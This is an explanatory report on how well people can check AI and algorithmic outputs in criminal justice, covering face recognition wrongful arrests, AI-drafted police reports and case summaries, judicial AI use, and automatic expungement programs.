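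The scores at which the framework recommends cash bail are the easiest thing to change, because changing them requires no new model and no retraining of judges. In Dane County, raising them would have brought the recommendations closer to the judge's own decisions. In Utah, judges disagreed with the framework in more than half of all cases, whether or not they saw the PSA. When judges and their court's official guidance disagree this often, either the judges are setting too much bail or the guidance does not reflect what the community wants. The people who run the court should find out which before they debate the algorithm.

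## Can an officer or examiner catch a false face recognition match?

An officer or examiner can catch most false matches when the photographs are good, but not reliably enough to justify an arrest. An examiner can check the software's answer on the spot, which a judge with a risk score cannot do. In a 2026 experiment, untrained people rejected about 80% of the hardest false matches. But police often work from worse photographs, and in some wrongful arrests an examiner, a detective and a witness all accepted the same wrong face.

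### How a search finds look-alikes

Police usually start with a picture of an unknown person, such as a frame from a shop's security video. Software converts the face into a list of numbers, compares it with every face in a database of driving licence or booking photographs, and gives each pair a similarity score. The highest-scoring faces form a ranked candidate list. An examiner compares the picture with these candidates and may choose one as an "investigative lead". As *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) explains, a second examiner may then compare the picture with that lead without seeing the other candidates.

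A ranked list has a top face even if the culprit is not in the database. That face belongs to whoever the software rates as most similar to the culprit, and a bigger database will usually contain a closer look-alike. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) searched for eight men in sets of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 booking photographs, leaving out the men's own pictures. The average similarity of the best wrong match rose from 0.18 to 0.25 to 0.41, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

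Requiring a minimum score helps, but not enough. Suppose the software wrongly matches only one in a million pairs of strangers. A search of 49 million photographs, the number in the Detroit case below, would still return about 49 wrong faces. (The real number could be very different, because error rates depend on image quality and on how many people in the database share the suspect's sex and race.)

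Checking a face recognition match is harder than an ordinary comparison because the software has picked the candidates out of millions for their resemblance, whereas two strangers chosen at random rarely look alike. Better software can even make the check harder. Argueta and colleagues cite an experiment by Clothier and colleagues in which a more accurate algorithm produced more confusing candidate lists, and examiners did worse whether or not the right person was on the list.

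### How well people compare faces

In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested 801 untrained people on real errors by four commercial algorithms. Each person saw 12 pairs of high-quality photographs, with no time limit and no hint of what the algorithm had decided. Nine of the pairs showed different people whom the algorithm had scored as similar. Participants accepted 8.5% of the false matches from a lenient setting as the same person, and 21% of those from the strictest setting tested.

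The strict setting still makes the whole system safer. It produces about a hundredth as many false matches, which far outweighs the rise in the share that people miss. But the human check adds less protection, because the remaining false matches are the closest look-alikes.

People also rejected a third of the true matches, so some of their success came from a readiness to answer "different". The experiment may have encouraged this, because three-quarters of the pairs showed different people. At the strictest setting, people accepted almost twice as many false matches from one algorithm as from another, although the algorithms were about equally accurate. A police force that buys software on accuracy alone could end up with mistakes that its examiners are less likely to notice.

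Older studies tested people on whole candidate lists, which are harder than pairs. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) used lists of eight Australian passport photographs. Untrained students were wrong on more than half of the lists, and passport officers who used face recognition software at work did no better. Seven specialist examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate than either group. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), students got 46% of such lists right, forensic examiners got 69%, and "super-recognisers", people with exceptional natural ability, got 76%.

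Selection and specialist training therefore seem to help, though even experts were wrong on roughly three lists in ten. Many police users are not experts. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) cites a US government report that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training.

### When people see the computer's answer

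*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) compared people alone, the software alone and people with the software. The 129 participants judged 78 pairs of faces. After each decision, they saw a simulated system's answer and could change their own. They knew the system was right 92% of the time.

People working alone were right 65% of the time. With the system's help they were right 79% of the time, well below the 92% they would have scored by copying its every answer, because they overruled some of its correct answers. On the six pairs where the system was wrong, people often followed it, and seeing its answer made them less accurate. They switched to the wrong answer in 33% of the trials where they had first been guessing, but in only 7% of those where they had felt certain.

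The faces disappeared before the system's answer appeared, so participants, unlike an examiner, could not look again. The experiment also doesn't show that police should remove the examiner, because it counted false matches and missed matches equally and half of its pairs showed the same person. On a police candidate list, nearly every face is of the wrong person, so an examiner who rejects many of them is useful even if they also reject some true leads.

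Other information on the screen can also mislead. Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 people to compare a suspect's face with those of three candidates, none of whom was the suspect. In one task, the candidates had randomly assigned similarity scores of 98, 90 and 84. People thought the higher-scoring faces looked more like the suspect, but were no more likely to pick them. In another task, the candidates had randomly assigned biographical details instead. The candidate described as having convictions for similar crimes received 51% of picks, about twice as many as either of the others. The first task used white faces and the second Black faces, so the results don't show that a criminal record misleads people more than a score does.

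Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding scores and personal details until the examiner has recorded a decision. They also suggest adding faces of people known to be innocent, for example because they died before the crime. An examiner who picks one of these has made a mistake, so a police force can measure its examiners' error rate during normal work.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a crime he had not committed, the 2018 theft of watches from a shop. The case began with a face recognition search, but several people then had a chance to stop it.

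The first was an examiner at the Michigan State Police. According to Argueta and colleagues, the search covered 49 million photographs and returned 243 candidates, and the examiner chose the one the software had ranked ninth for similarity. The mistake was therefore the examiner's as well as the software's.

The detective then put Williams's licence photograph in a line-up, instead of looking for evidence that didn't depend on Williams's face, such as where he had been on the day of the theft. The woman who picked out the photograph worked in security for the shop and had seen the thief only in the same video.

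A magistrate then approved an arrest warrant. Williams later sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, alleging that the detective had misled the magistrate by omitting information from the warrant application, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. A magistrate who doesn't know how weak a match is, or that the "witness" saw only a video, has little reason to refuse a warrant.

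Officers arrested Williams outside his home in front of his family, and he spent the night in jail. At his interview the next day, he held the video image of the thief beside his own face, and the detectives could see the difference. No one had compared the image with him in person before then.

### Why a line-up is not independent confirmation

In an ordinary line-up, police suspect someone because of other evidence, such as a fingerprint or a stolen phone. If that suspect is innocent, he will usually look no more like the culprit than anyone else of his general description, so a witness who picks him adds new evidence. After a face recognition search, an innocent suspect is in the line-up because he looks like the culprit, and the same resemblance is likely to mislead the witness.

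Argueta and colleagues tested this with 104 students. Each student learned a man's face by sorting photographs of him from photographs of others, took a short break, and then looked at six photographs one at a time. Some line-ups contained the man, and others the best look-alike from a search.

| Suspect in the line-up | Students who picked the suspect |
|---|---|
| The right man | 55% |
| Look-alike from 500 photographs | 8% |
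| Look-alike from 5,000 photographs | 9% |
| Look-alike from 24,000 photographs | 20% |

With the smallest database, students were almost seven times as likely to pick the right man as to pick the look-alike (55% against 8%). With the largest, they were less than three times as likely. If one in ten of a police force's leads is right, a witness picking the suspect would raise the chance that he is the culprit from 10% to roughly 43% with the smallest database, but only to roughly 23% with the largest. Police databases are often a thousand times larger than the largest one in the study.

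The students who chose someone were also slightly more confident with the largest database than with the middle one, so a witness's confidence would not reveal the problem. The experiment was limited to photographs of Black men, and the students had studied the face calmly, unlike a robbery victim.

Argueta and colleagues list nine wrongful arrests in which a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up after a face recognition search. One was the arrest of Porcha Woodruff in Detroit. She was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description of the culprit didn't mention pregnancy. The line-up used an old licence photograph of her, although a newer one existed.

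### The settlement and later cases

Detroit agreed in June 2024 to pay Williams $300,000, as White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The city did not admit liability. The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy* sets out the main terms:

- Police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face recognition result, or because of a line-up that directly follows one.
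- Police may not hold a line-up based only on a face recognition lead. They first need independent and reliable evidence that links the suspect to the crime.
- Officers receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department audits every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

The court can enforce the agreement for four years. The rule on line-ups is the most important because it prohibits the procedure that led to Williams's arrest. Indiana enacted a similar rule in 2026.

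Detroit had already tried a weaker rule. After the Williams case, the police department required three independent sign-offs and said a match was only a tip, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Facial recognition false arrest of man by Detroit police wins settlement*. Police arrested Woodruff under that policy in 2023.

Such "investigative lead only" policies have also failed elsewhere. The ACLU of Maryland told the state's police that in most known wrongful arrests, officers had received such a warning and made the arrest anyway. In Florence, Kentucky, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, although their policy treated face recognition only as a source of leads. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit against the detective go ahead, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests based on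 "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The detective can still contest the facts.

Another lawsuit concerns Angela Lipps, whom US Marshals arrested in Tennessee in July 2025. She spent about six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. CBS News reported over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years (*Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*). These cases show how the checks fail, but they can't be used to estimate the failure rate because nobody knows how many false matches examiners rejected in the same period.

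### Two people or a lead only

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers remote biometric identification, which includes searching footage for a face. The body using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Police must follow this rule by default, but law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses are exempt where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. A country can therefore exempt its police, even though a false match can do the most harm when police act on it.

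The word "separately" matters because one person's decision can influence another's. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, participants' decisions moved towards what they were told a fictional super-recogniser had decided. People who were good at recognising faces were no less affected. A second examiner should therefore not see the first one's answer. The Act doesn't say this explicitly, and its preamble suggests that it could be enough for the system to log both checks automatically.

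The results of Edakoth and colleagues give a rough idea of what a second person adds. If two untrained people made unrelated mistakes, both would accept only about 4% of the hardest false matches, compared with 21% for one person. The true figure would be higher, because a close look-alike tends to fool everyone. Requiring both people to agree would also miss more true matches. One person recognised 67% of them, but two would both recognise only about 45% on the same assumption. Trained examiners should do better on both counts.

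Having two examiners compare the faces improves accuracy, but some look-alikes will fool any number of examiners, so police also need a policy that treats a match only as a lead. The policy must define what counts as further evidence, as Detroit's settlement does, because otherwise a detective can satisfy it with a line-up.

### Live face recognition on British streets

In live face recognition, cameras on a van or lamp post scan everyone who passes and compare each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If the similarity score for a match is high enough, officers nearby receive an alert and have only moments to decide whether to stop the person.

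London's Metropolitan Police makes a strong case for live facial recognition. Its report *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) says the force made 962 arrests using the technology in the year to September 2025. More than a quarter were of people involved in violence against women and girls. Total arrests have since passed 2,100. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the cameras scanned over three million faces that year and produced ten false alerts. Officers did not stop four of those ten people, and arrested none of them.

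If each arrest followed a correct alert, no more than about 1% of alerts were false. An officer may therefore go months without seeing a mistake, which makes it hard to stay alert to errors. Haste may affect accuracy less than one would expect. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, people who saw the faces for two seconds changed their answers more often than those who saw them for ten, but their final accuracy was nearly the same (78% versus 80%).

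The better safeguard is that the officer can talk to the person and check their name. An innocent person who is wrongly flagged then usually faces a short stop rather than a night in jail. Even a short stop is a harm, and it may not affect all racial groups equally. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Even if 40% of passers-by had been Black, chance alone would make eight or more of the ten Black only about 1% of the time, though the make-up of the watchlist could also have contributed.

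Results also vary widely by location. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, police made 173 arrests from over 470,000 passers-by (SC Media, *London police to expand live facial recognition use*, 2026). A trial by London's rail police cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, but led directly to no arrests and produced one false match (Liang, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, 2026). These figures don't measure how many wanted people the cameras missed, or how many of those arrested the police would have found anyway.

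Big Brother Watch (2025), a British civil liberties group, calls live face recognition mass surveillance, an objection that would apply even if every alert were correct. EU rules are much stricter than Britain's. Police there may use the technology in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime, and normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority.

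The Metropolitan Police defeated a court challenge to its use of face recognition in 2026. In November the British government said it would introduce a law with specific powers and duties for the police, and a new independent body to enforce standards, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). Until Parliament passes that law, each force's own policy largely determines how carefully an officer must check an alert before stopping someone.

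## Can a person check a case record that AI has written?

A person can check the statements in an AI-written record, but usually has to go back to the source to find what is missing. That takes about as long as working without AI, so an agency that checks records thoroughly won't save much time. In policing, independent studies have so far not found that AI makes reports faster to write or improves their quality.

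### What a check can find

Suppose a school refers a teaching assistant to a safeguarding agency, and the file has 60 pages and 12 facts that matter. An AI summary gives 11 of them correctly, each with a link to the right page. A caseworker who follows all 11 links finds no mistakes. The summary omits the twelfth fact, an earlier complaint on page 43, and has no link to that page. If the caseworker also reads six of the 60 pages at random, there is a one in ten chance that page 43 is among them.

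The caseworker would find the complaint by reading all 60 pages, but would then spend longer on the case than without a summary. The tool saves reading time only if people leave some of the source unread.

A fluent summary describes what happened, so a caseworker can feel that they know the case and stop there. A risk score creates less of this problem, because a child abuse screener who sees a score of 15 still has to read the allegation to find out what happened. But a summary has the advantage that every statement in it is already true or false when the caseworker reads it.

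An agency could also reverse the order, so that the caseworker reads the file first and the AI summary second. The summary may then draw attention to something the caseworker missed. This would save no time, but it might improve decisions.

### Referrals to the UK's barred lists

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps the lists of people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Its caseworkers now get an AI summary with each referral that arrives through the online portal. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) describes what the DBS disclosed about the tool in a government transparency record that October.

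About 16 caseworkers handle roughly 1,200 referrals a month at triage, the first look at a case. When a caseworker first opens a case, they see the tool's summary of the evidence, with citations. According to the record, caseworkers "still review the evidence and make all decisions as before".

The tool uses three models. One searches the documents for relevant passages, another writes captions for images, and OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, which runs on Amazon's servers, writes the text. Automated checks then test whether the summary follows from the passages the search found. Illingworth mainly objects that these checks don't test whether the search found the right passages. If the search misses a page, the summary can still be faithful to the other pages, pass every check and have working citations.

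The DBS tested the tool on made-up data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and then on about 140 real cases. It has published no accuracy figure. Even if testers found no serious omissions in the 140 real cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.1%, or about 25 referrals a month. This upper limit is approximately 3/*n* for *n* cases, at a 95% confidence level.

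The DBS names over-reliance as a risk and plans to address it through training, guidance, mandatory review of the source material, management oversight and quality assurance. Illingworth complains that this amounts to telling people to rely on the tool less. That criticism doesn't entirely fit quality assurance, because auditors who read whole files could measure how often summaries omit something important. But they would rarely catch an omission in a particular case. If 24 of the 1,200 summaries had a serious omission and auditors read 60 files a month, they would find about one of the 24 on average, and none in roughly three months out of ten.

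Mandatory review is also more realistic than it sounds, because each caseworker gets three or four referrals a day. If triage is their only task, they have around two hours for each referral, and they could read many of the files in that time. But if caseworkers read the files, the summaries save the DBS little time.

Mistakes against the person referred are easier to correct than mistakes in their favour. If the DBS is minded to bar someone, it sends them the information it relies on and gives them eight weeks to respond. But if an omission leads a caseworker to close the case at triage, the person has no reason to complain, and the children they work with don't know there was anything to check.

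The DBS does need help with its workload. It reports that referrals have risen over five years, as has the number of criminal record checks, which reached almost 7.4 million in a year. A tired caseworker can also miss details in a long file. To find out whether the summaries help, the DBS would have to give some caseworkers the file alone and others the file with the summary, and count what each group missed.

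### Notes on families

Social workers increasingly use transcription tools that record a conversation and draft the case note. Staff often write notes from memory hours after a visit, so a recording could preserve details they would forget. The notes people write are also hard to use. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which caseworkers struggled to find the core issues in dense files.

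The AI drafts contain errors. In early 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published a study of AI drafting tools at 17 English and Scottish councils. One social worker described a summary that wrongly indicated a client had suicidal thoughts. The worker who was in the room can catch that error, but a colleague who takes over the case a year later can't unless the council has kept the recording.

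Stephen Hall, a consultant on care records, makes a similar point in a brief on how records are passed between services. Hall (2026) argues that besides being accurate, a record needs to show later readers who said what, what somebody inferred and what changed. If an AI draft turns a handwritten "Mum seemed flat" into "the mother presented with low mood", what was plainly the worker's impression looks like a clinical finding.

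A case from Victoria, Australia, shows how a draft can keep a fact but reverse its meaning. In 2024 the state's privacy regulator reported on a child protection worker who had used ChatGPT for a court report about a young child's safety. The agency had received information that the father used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but the court report presented the doll as a strength, a sign that the parents provided age-appropriate toys. A reviewer who checked only whether the doll appeared in the file would have missed the error.

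The regulator found that the report understated the risk to the child, although the error did not change the outcome of the case. The worker had also put sensitive information about the family into a public service run by a foreign company. The regulator ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools. The block protects privacy, but staff who are short of time still have a reason to look for a tool, and an approved one could make the same mistake about the doll.

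Moon and colleagues tested a more modest use at a large Canadian child welfare agency, which worried that it stayed involved with some families for too long. They used Llama 3.1, a 2024 language model, to find case notes that showed progress towards each family's agreed goals. The agency could run the model on its own computers, so the files stayed in-house. The tools could help flag progress and gaps in the work, but they missed developments that took social work training to recognise, which is where workers most wanted help. A current model might do better, but a worker would still learn little when it did not flag a case.

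### Police reports from body-camera audio

Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, sells Draft One, which transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and drafts a report for the officer to edit and approve. Hundreds of US departments use it, according to *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026). Officers trying it in Warren, Michigan, had to write as little as 10% of the narrative themselves.

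The report matters because prosecutors use it to decide on charges and negotiate pleas, and almost all American convictions come from guilty pleas. Most cases have no trial at which a lawyer could question the officer about the report.

Departments adopt the tool mainly because they are short of staff. Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026) describes Michigan forces that struggle to fill basic posts, and quotes Axon's description of the product as "a force multiplier" that halves writing time. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025), though critical overall, adds that officers accidentally leave out minor details and sometimes write reports late, and that software could in theory reduce both problems.

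The best-known error in an AI-drafted police report was harmless. In Heber City, Utah, a draft said that an officer had turned into a frog because a camera had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* from a television. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) argues that such mistakes are the safest kind because nobody would approve them. A dangerous draft would say that a suspect reached "into" his waistband when he had only reached "toward" it. The wording differs by only a few letters, but "into" can justify a search or a shooting.

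Australian police found an error of this dangerous kind in 2026, when an officer tested Draft One on an old case. Draft One wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. According to the officer, the woman had said on the recording that there were "no threats or anything like that". The officer caught the mistake, but this was a test, and the officer's whole task was to look for errors.

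Omissions are a problem here too, because the software works from sound. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, the deputy police chief in Anchorage, Alaska, pointed out that the camera's audio doesn't capture what officers see but don't mention. Officers have to remember to add those details.

An officer is better placed to check an AI draft than a DBS caseworker, because the officer was at the scene. But the officer's memory is then the main check on the draft, and the ACLU warns that reading the draft can contaminate that memory. An officer who reads that the suspect reached into his waistband may come to remember it that way, and later honestly say so under oath. The ACLU considers this problem impossible to solve even in theory, which seems too strong, because a department could have officers record a short account of their own before they see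 the draft. This would take some of the time that the tool is meant to save.

### Do the drafts save time or improve accuracy?

Police forces have reported that using AI to write reports saves a lot of time. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported in 2024 that police in Fort Collins, Colorado, took an average of eight minutes to produce a report with Draft One and 23 minutes without it. Officers in Campbell, California, said it had saved them about 50 hours in the first month.

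The first randomised trial of AI software for writing police reports found no time saving. *No Man's Hand* (2024), by the criminologist and former police officer Ian Adams and colleagues, covered 755 reports by 85 officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, only some of whom had access to the software. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* explains that the researchers used time stamps to measure how long officers took from starting a report to filing it, which included checking and editing.

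The Fort Collins comparison may be misleading if officers chose the tool for short, simple incidents, which would have been quicker to write up anyway. This is plausible because some police customers said Draft One did worse with long interviews, pursuits and traffic accidents. Random assignment removes this problem.

Anchorage police later found no time saving either. The ACLU quotes Adams's summary of other research, including a 2025 study in which a different police tool added 18.5 minutes to each incident. AI note-taking saved doctors about 13 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled appointments but didn't reduce their after-hours work. The Manchester trial is now two years old, and newer versions of the software may make fewer mistakes for officers to fix, but faster drafting wouldn't shorten a proper check against the recording.

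In a newer study of report quality, which the ACLU also describes, researchers gave 80 police reports to 92 senior officers who had spent an average of 22 years approving such reports. Officers had written 20 of the reports with Draft One, and the reviewers did no better than chance at identifying them. They rated the AI-assisted reports no better overall than the others, and less accurate. Using the tool moved a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th in perceived accuracy.

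The accuracy result is only suggestive. It passes the usual 5% threshold (*p* = 0.038), but the reviewers rated each report on five measures. If the five were unrelated and the tool made no difference, at least one would pass about 23% of the time. The ratings are also the reviewers' impressions of accuracy. A stronger test would have someone watch the footage and count the errors and omissions in both kinds of report.

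The coin-flip result matters for oversight regardless of the ratings, because a sergeant who can't recognise an AI draft can give it extra scrutiny only if the officer discloses it. Some departments have made disclosure less likely. AM 920 The Answer's *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice* says that police in Lafayette, Indiana, and in Fort Collins switched off the software's default transparency settings. Elsewhere, officers pasted AI text into reports they presented as their own, so their chiefs didn't know which reports the AI had drafted.

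### What the officer signs

California and Utah have passed laws that make officers responsible for checking what AI has written. California's *Penal Code section 13663*, which began as SB 524, covers drafts made from camera recordings and from an officer's dictation. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, applies to any police record written with generative AI.

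| | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Must the report disclose the use of AI? | Yes, and name each program | Yes |
| What does the officer certify? | That they reviewed the report and its facts are true and correct | That they read and reviewed it for accuracy |
| Must the agency keep the first draft? | Yes, for as long as it keeps the report | No rule |
| Must it record who used the AI and which footage went in? | Yes | No rule |

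California's signature commits an officer to more than Utah's does. A Utah officer who read the draft carefully and missed an error has still certified truthfully. A California officer has vouched for the facts themselves, and so can't easily blame the software for a false statement. Vouching for the facts makes the officer answerable for an error but does little to help the officer find it. Neither law requires officers to watch the footage or write down their own recollection first.

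California's rule that the first AI draft must be kept is more useful. EFF found that Draft One kept no record of which words came from the AI and which from the officer, so nobody could tell how much officers were correcting. EFF supported the bill because a saved first draft lets judges, defence lawyers and auditors see what the officer changed.

An auditor who has the footage can count the errors in the first draft and in the signed report to find how many the officer removed. The number of changes alone, like an override rate, doesn't show how good the checking was. Reports written without AI would provide the third comparison, people working alone. California doesn't require these comparisons, but it requires agencies to keep most of the necessary records. Under the state's law, a draft is not an officer's statement, so a defence lawyer who finds a false claim in the draft can't simply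 present that claim as something the officer said.

Utah came close to going further with the *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), which would have made police publish which safeguard settings their software offers and whether officers may switch them off. One such setting requires a minimum amount of editing before an officer can finish a report. Another inserts obvious errors into drafts to check whether the officer removes them. These errors can reveal an officer who doesn't read the draft, but not one who reads it without comparing it with the recording, because an obvious error can be spotted from the draft alone.

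The bill would not have required any department to use these settings, and a breach of its rules would not have kept a report out of court. The state senate passed it 28 to 0, but the house killed it in March by striking its enacting clause, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) page.

Some officials would rather wait. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, has told police not to use AI for their reports. A City of Berkeley (2026) report advised the council to wait for more research or run a pilot with a research institution. Few departments could run a good evaluation on their own. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, about three-quarters of US law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers and so very few IT staff.

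### Judges who use AI

The judiciary of England and Wales published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* in October 2026. It allows AI to support judges but not to decide cases or replace their reasoning or assessment of evidence. Its checking requirement is stricter than those in the American police laws. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, reported that the judge responsible must review, verify and approve anything an AI tool produces for their work.

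Judges may use only approved tools, with web access disabled, and a steering group assesses each new use, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. Pilots have covered summaries, transcripts, redaction and chronologies, and have tested how much human checking each tool needs. Testing this is sensible because the work of checking can vary greatly. A judge can check a redacted page by looking at it, but would have to read an entire thousand-page bundle to check a summary of it.

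According to Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*, the judiciary's October 2025 guidance accepts AI for summarising long texts but warns against using it for legal research. The warning was given because language models have repeatedly invented cases. In a 2025 London case, 18 of the 45 authorities that lawyers cited did not exist.

An invented case is dangerous when nobody looks it up, but looking it up takes a minute, and the opposing lawyer has every reason to do so. Finding a fact that a summary left out takes much longer. On ease of checking alone, the guidance should call for more caution with summaries than with legal research. Its ranking is easier to defend if other errors in legal research are counted, such as misreading a real precedent or failing to find one.

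Judges have missed invented material too. In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings with errors that included false quotations. Lawyers in the cases had spotted the problems. The judges later told a senator that an intern and a law clerk had used ChatGPT and Perplexity, and that the rulings had gone out before the usual review. Both rulings carried a judge's name, and a rule requiring judges to approve every AI output would have helped only if people had followed it.

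Other rules require evidence that the check took place. In India, a 2025 Kerala High Court policy bars the state's district courts from using AI to reach findings or judgments, and requires them to record each use of AI and how a person verified the result. UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for courts also call for human oversight of AI.

English courts may soon also ask whether AI was used to prepare evidence. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts, recommended that people declare any use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that a judge gave expert witnesses a similar instruction within weeks. A declaration helps most with a witness of fact, whose own words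 are the evidence. If the opposing lawyer knows software drafted the statement, they can ask the witness in court to describe the events again without it.

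## Do some criminal justice reforms work better without a person approving each case?

At least one reform, clearing old convictions, works better without a person approving each case. Few people ever ask a court to clear their convictions when they have to, and a program that applies the same rule to everyone reaches far more of them. Race-blind charging software hides signs of race in police reports without anyone approving each deletion, but nobody has yet shown that this makes prosecutors' decisions fairer. Tools that search for excessive sentences or police misconduct still need a person to judge each result.

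### Clearing old convictions

Many US states let people ask a court to clear old convictions so they no longer appear in most background checks. In *Expungement of Criminal Convictions*, Prescott and Starr (2020) found that only 6.5% of eligible people in Michigan cleared their record within five years of qualifying.

According to Route Fifty's *Expunging Criminal Records Offers Clear Benefits* (2019), police told researchers that most people never applied for expungement. Judges were therefore not the main obstacle, although the researchers' data did not include failed applications. Law360's *Research Boosts Push For Automatic Expungements* reports that applying meant getting fingerprinted at a police station, paying a notary, and making several trips to court.

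"Clean slate" laws remove the need to apply to have a criminal record cleared. A program searches the state's records for convictions that meet a fixed rule, such as a minor offence followed by seven years without another, and clears them. This doesn't require AI. Ingram (2026), in *After delays, CT clears Clean Slate criminal erasure backlog*, reported that Connecticut had erased the records of all 170,000 eligible people. At Michigan's rate, about 11,000 of them would have cleared their records by petition in five years.

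That comparison is rough, because the two states have different rules and Connecticut's total includes only people the state could identify. But even a program that missed a fifth of eligible people would reach a far larger share of them than petitions did in Michigan.

Automatic clearance can still be slow. Connecticut finished only after years of delay, and New Jersey was still waiting for its automated system seven years after its 2019 law, according to the R Street Institute's *New Jersey Promised a Clean Slate Seven Years Ago* (2026).

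The Michigan study is stronger evidence against making people apply than against requiring human approval. A state could have a program find the eligible records and send judges the list for approval. At five minutes each, 170,000 records would take one judge about seven years of full-time work. If the law left the judge no discretion, the judge would spend that time confirming dates and offences the program had already checked.

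### Bad matches and missing data

A clearance program can be only as accurate as the records it searches. If an old file shows an arrest but not how the case ended, the program can't determine whether the rule applies and will probably leave the record alone. If two people share a name and date of birth, the program may attach one person's recent conviction to the other and wrongly leave the other's older record uncleared. If a misspelled name splits one person's history in two, the program can miss a later conviction and clear an older record that doesn't qualify.

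States can reduce these errors by matching fingerprints as well as names, asking courts to fill in missing outcomes, and sending doubtful matches to a clerk. They can also keep the petition process for people the program misses.

The backup works only if people know whether the program has cleared their record. Baber (2026), in *CT erased 170,000 criminal records. Most of those people don't know it*, argues that a law that clears records without telling anyone is only half finished. Hill (2026), in *Delaware accelerates criminal expungements but some don't know if records are cleared*, describes the same problem in Delaware, which has expunged close to 280,000 low-level crimes. People who aren't told can't report a mistake and may keep avoiding jobs they could now get.

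People rarely complain when the state clears their record by mistake, so the state would have to check a random sample of cleared records to learn how often this happens.

### The case for individual review

Virginia's clean slate law took effect in July 2026. *Many Virginians’ criminal convictions about to be sealed under ‘Clean Slate’ law* (Egitto, 2026) reported that the state expected to seal over 100,000 records automatically. Critics object that people may unknowingly live or work closely with someone who has a past conviction.

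The UNC School of Government's *Do Expunctions Matter?* reports Prescott and Starr's finding that only 6% of people who cleared a record in Michigan were rearrested within five years. But those people had made the effort to apply, and a judge had approved each application. People whose records a program clears may reoffend more often, although Virginia's rule requires seven years without reoffending.

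People's wages rose by over 22% within a year of having their records cleared, compared with their earlier wage trajectory. Some of them probably applied for clearance because they were about to look for work, so a program that clears everyone's record might produce a smaller average gain.

Virginia still requires people to petition to have low-level felonies sealed, which they can do only after at least ten years with a clean record. This lets a judge consider the individual, but if Virginians apply as rarely as people did in Michigan, most of those eligible will never get a decision. A program could file the petition for them and leave the decision to the judge.

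### How race-blind charging works

Most of the systems described so far produce an answer for a person to check. In race-blind charging, the software instead limits what the person sees, so that the prosecutor's first decision can serve as a check on the second. California has required this since January 2025 under Penal Code section 741, which the Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging* (2026) sets out:

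1. The prosecutor's office removes direct signs of race from the police report's narrative, either by hand or with software.
2. A prosecutor who doesn't know the hidden facts reads this version and decides whether to charge the suspect, but not with which crime.
3. The prosecutor then reviews the full file and makes the real decision.
4. If the two decisions differ, the prosecutor must record the change and explain it. Anyone can request the explanation after sentencing or dismissal, subject to legal privilege.

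Offices may exempt some cases, including homicides, hate crimes, domestic violence, and fights captured on video. If an office can't complete a blind review, it must record why.

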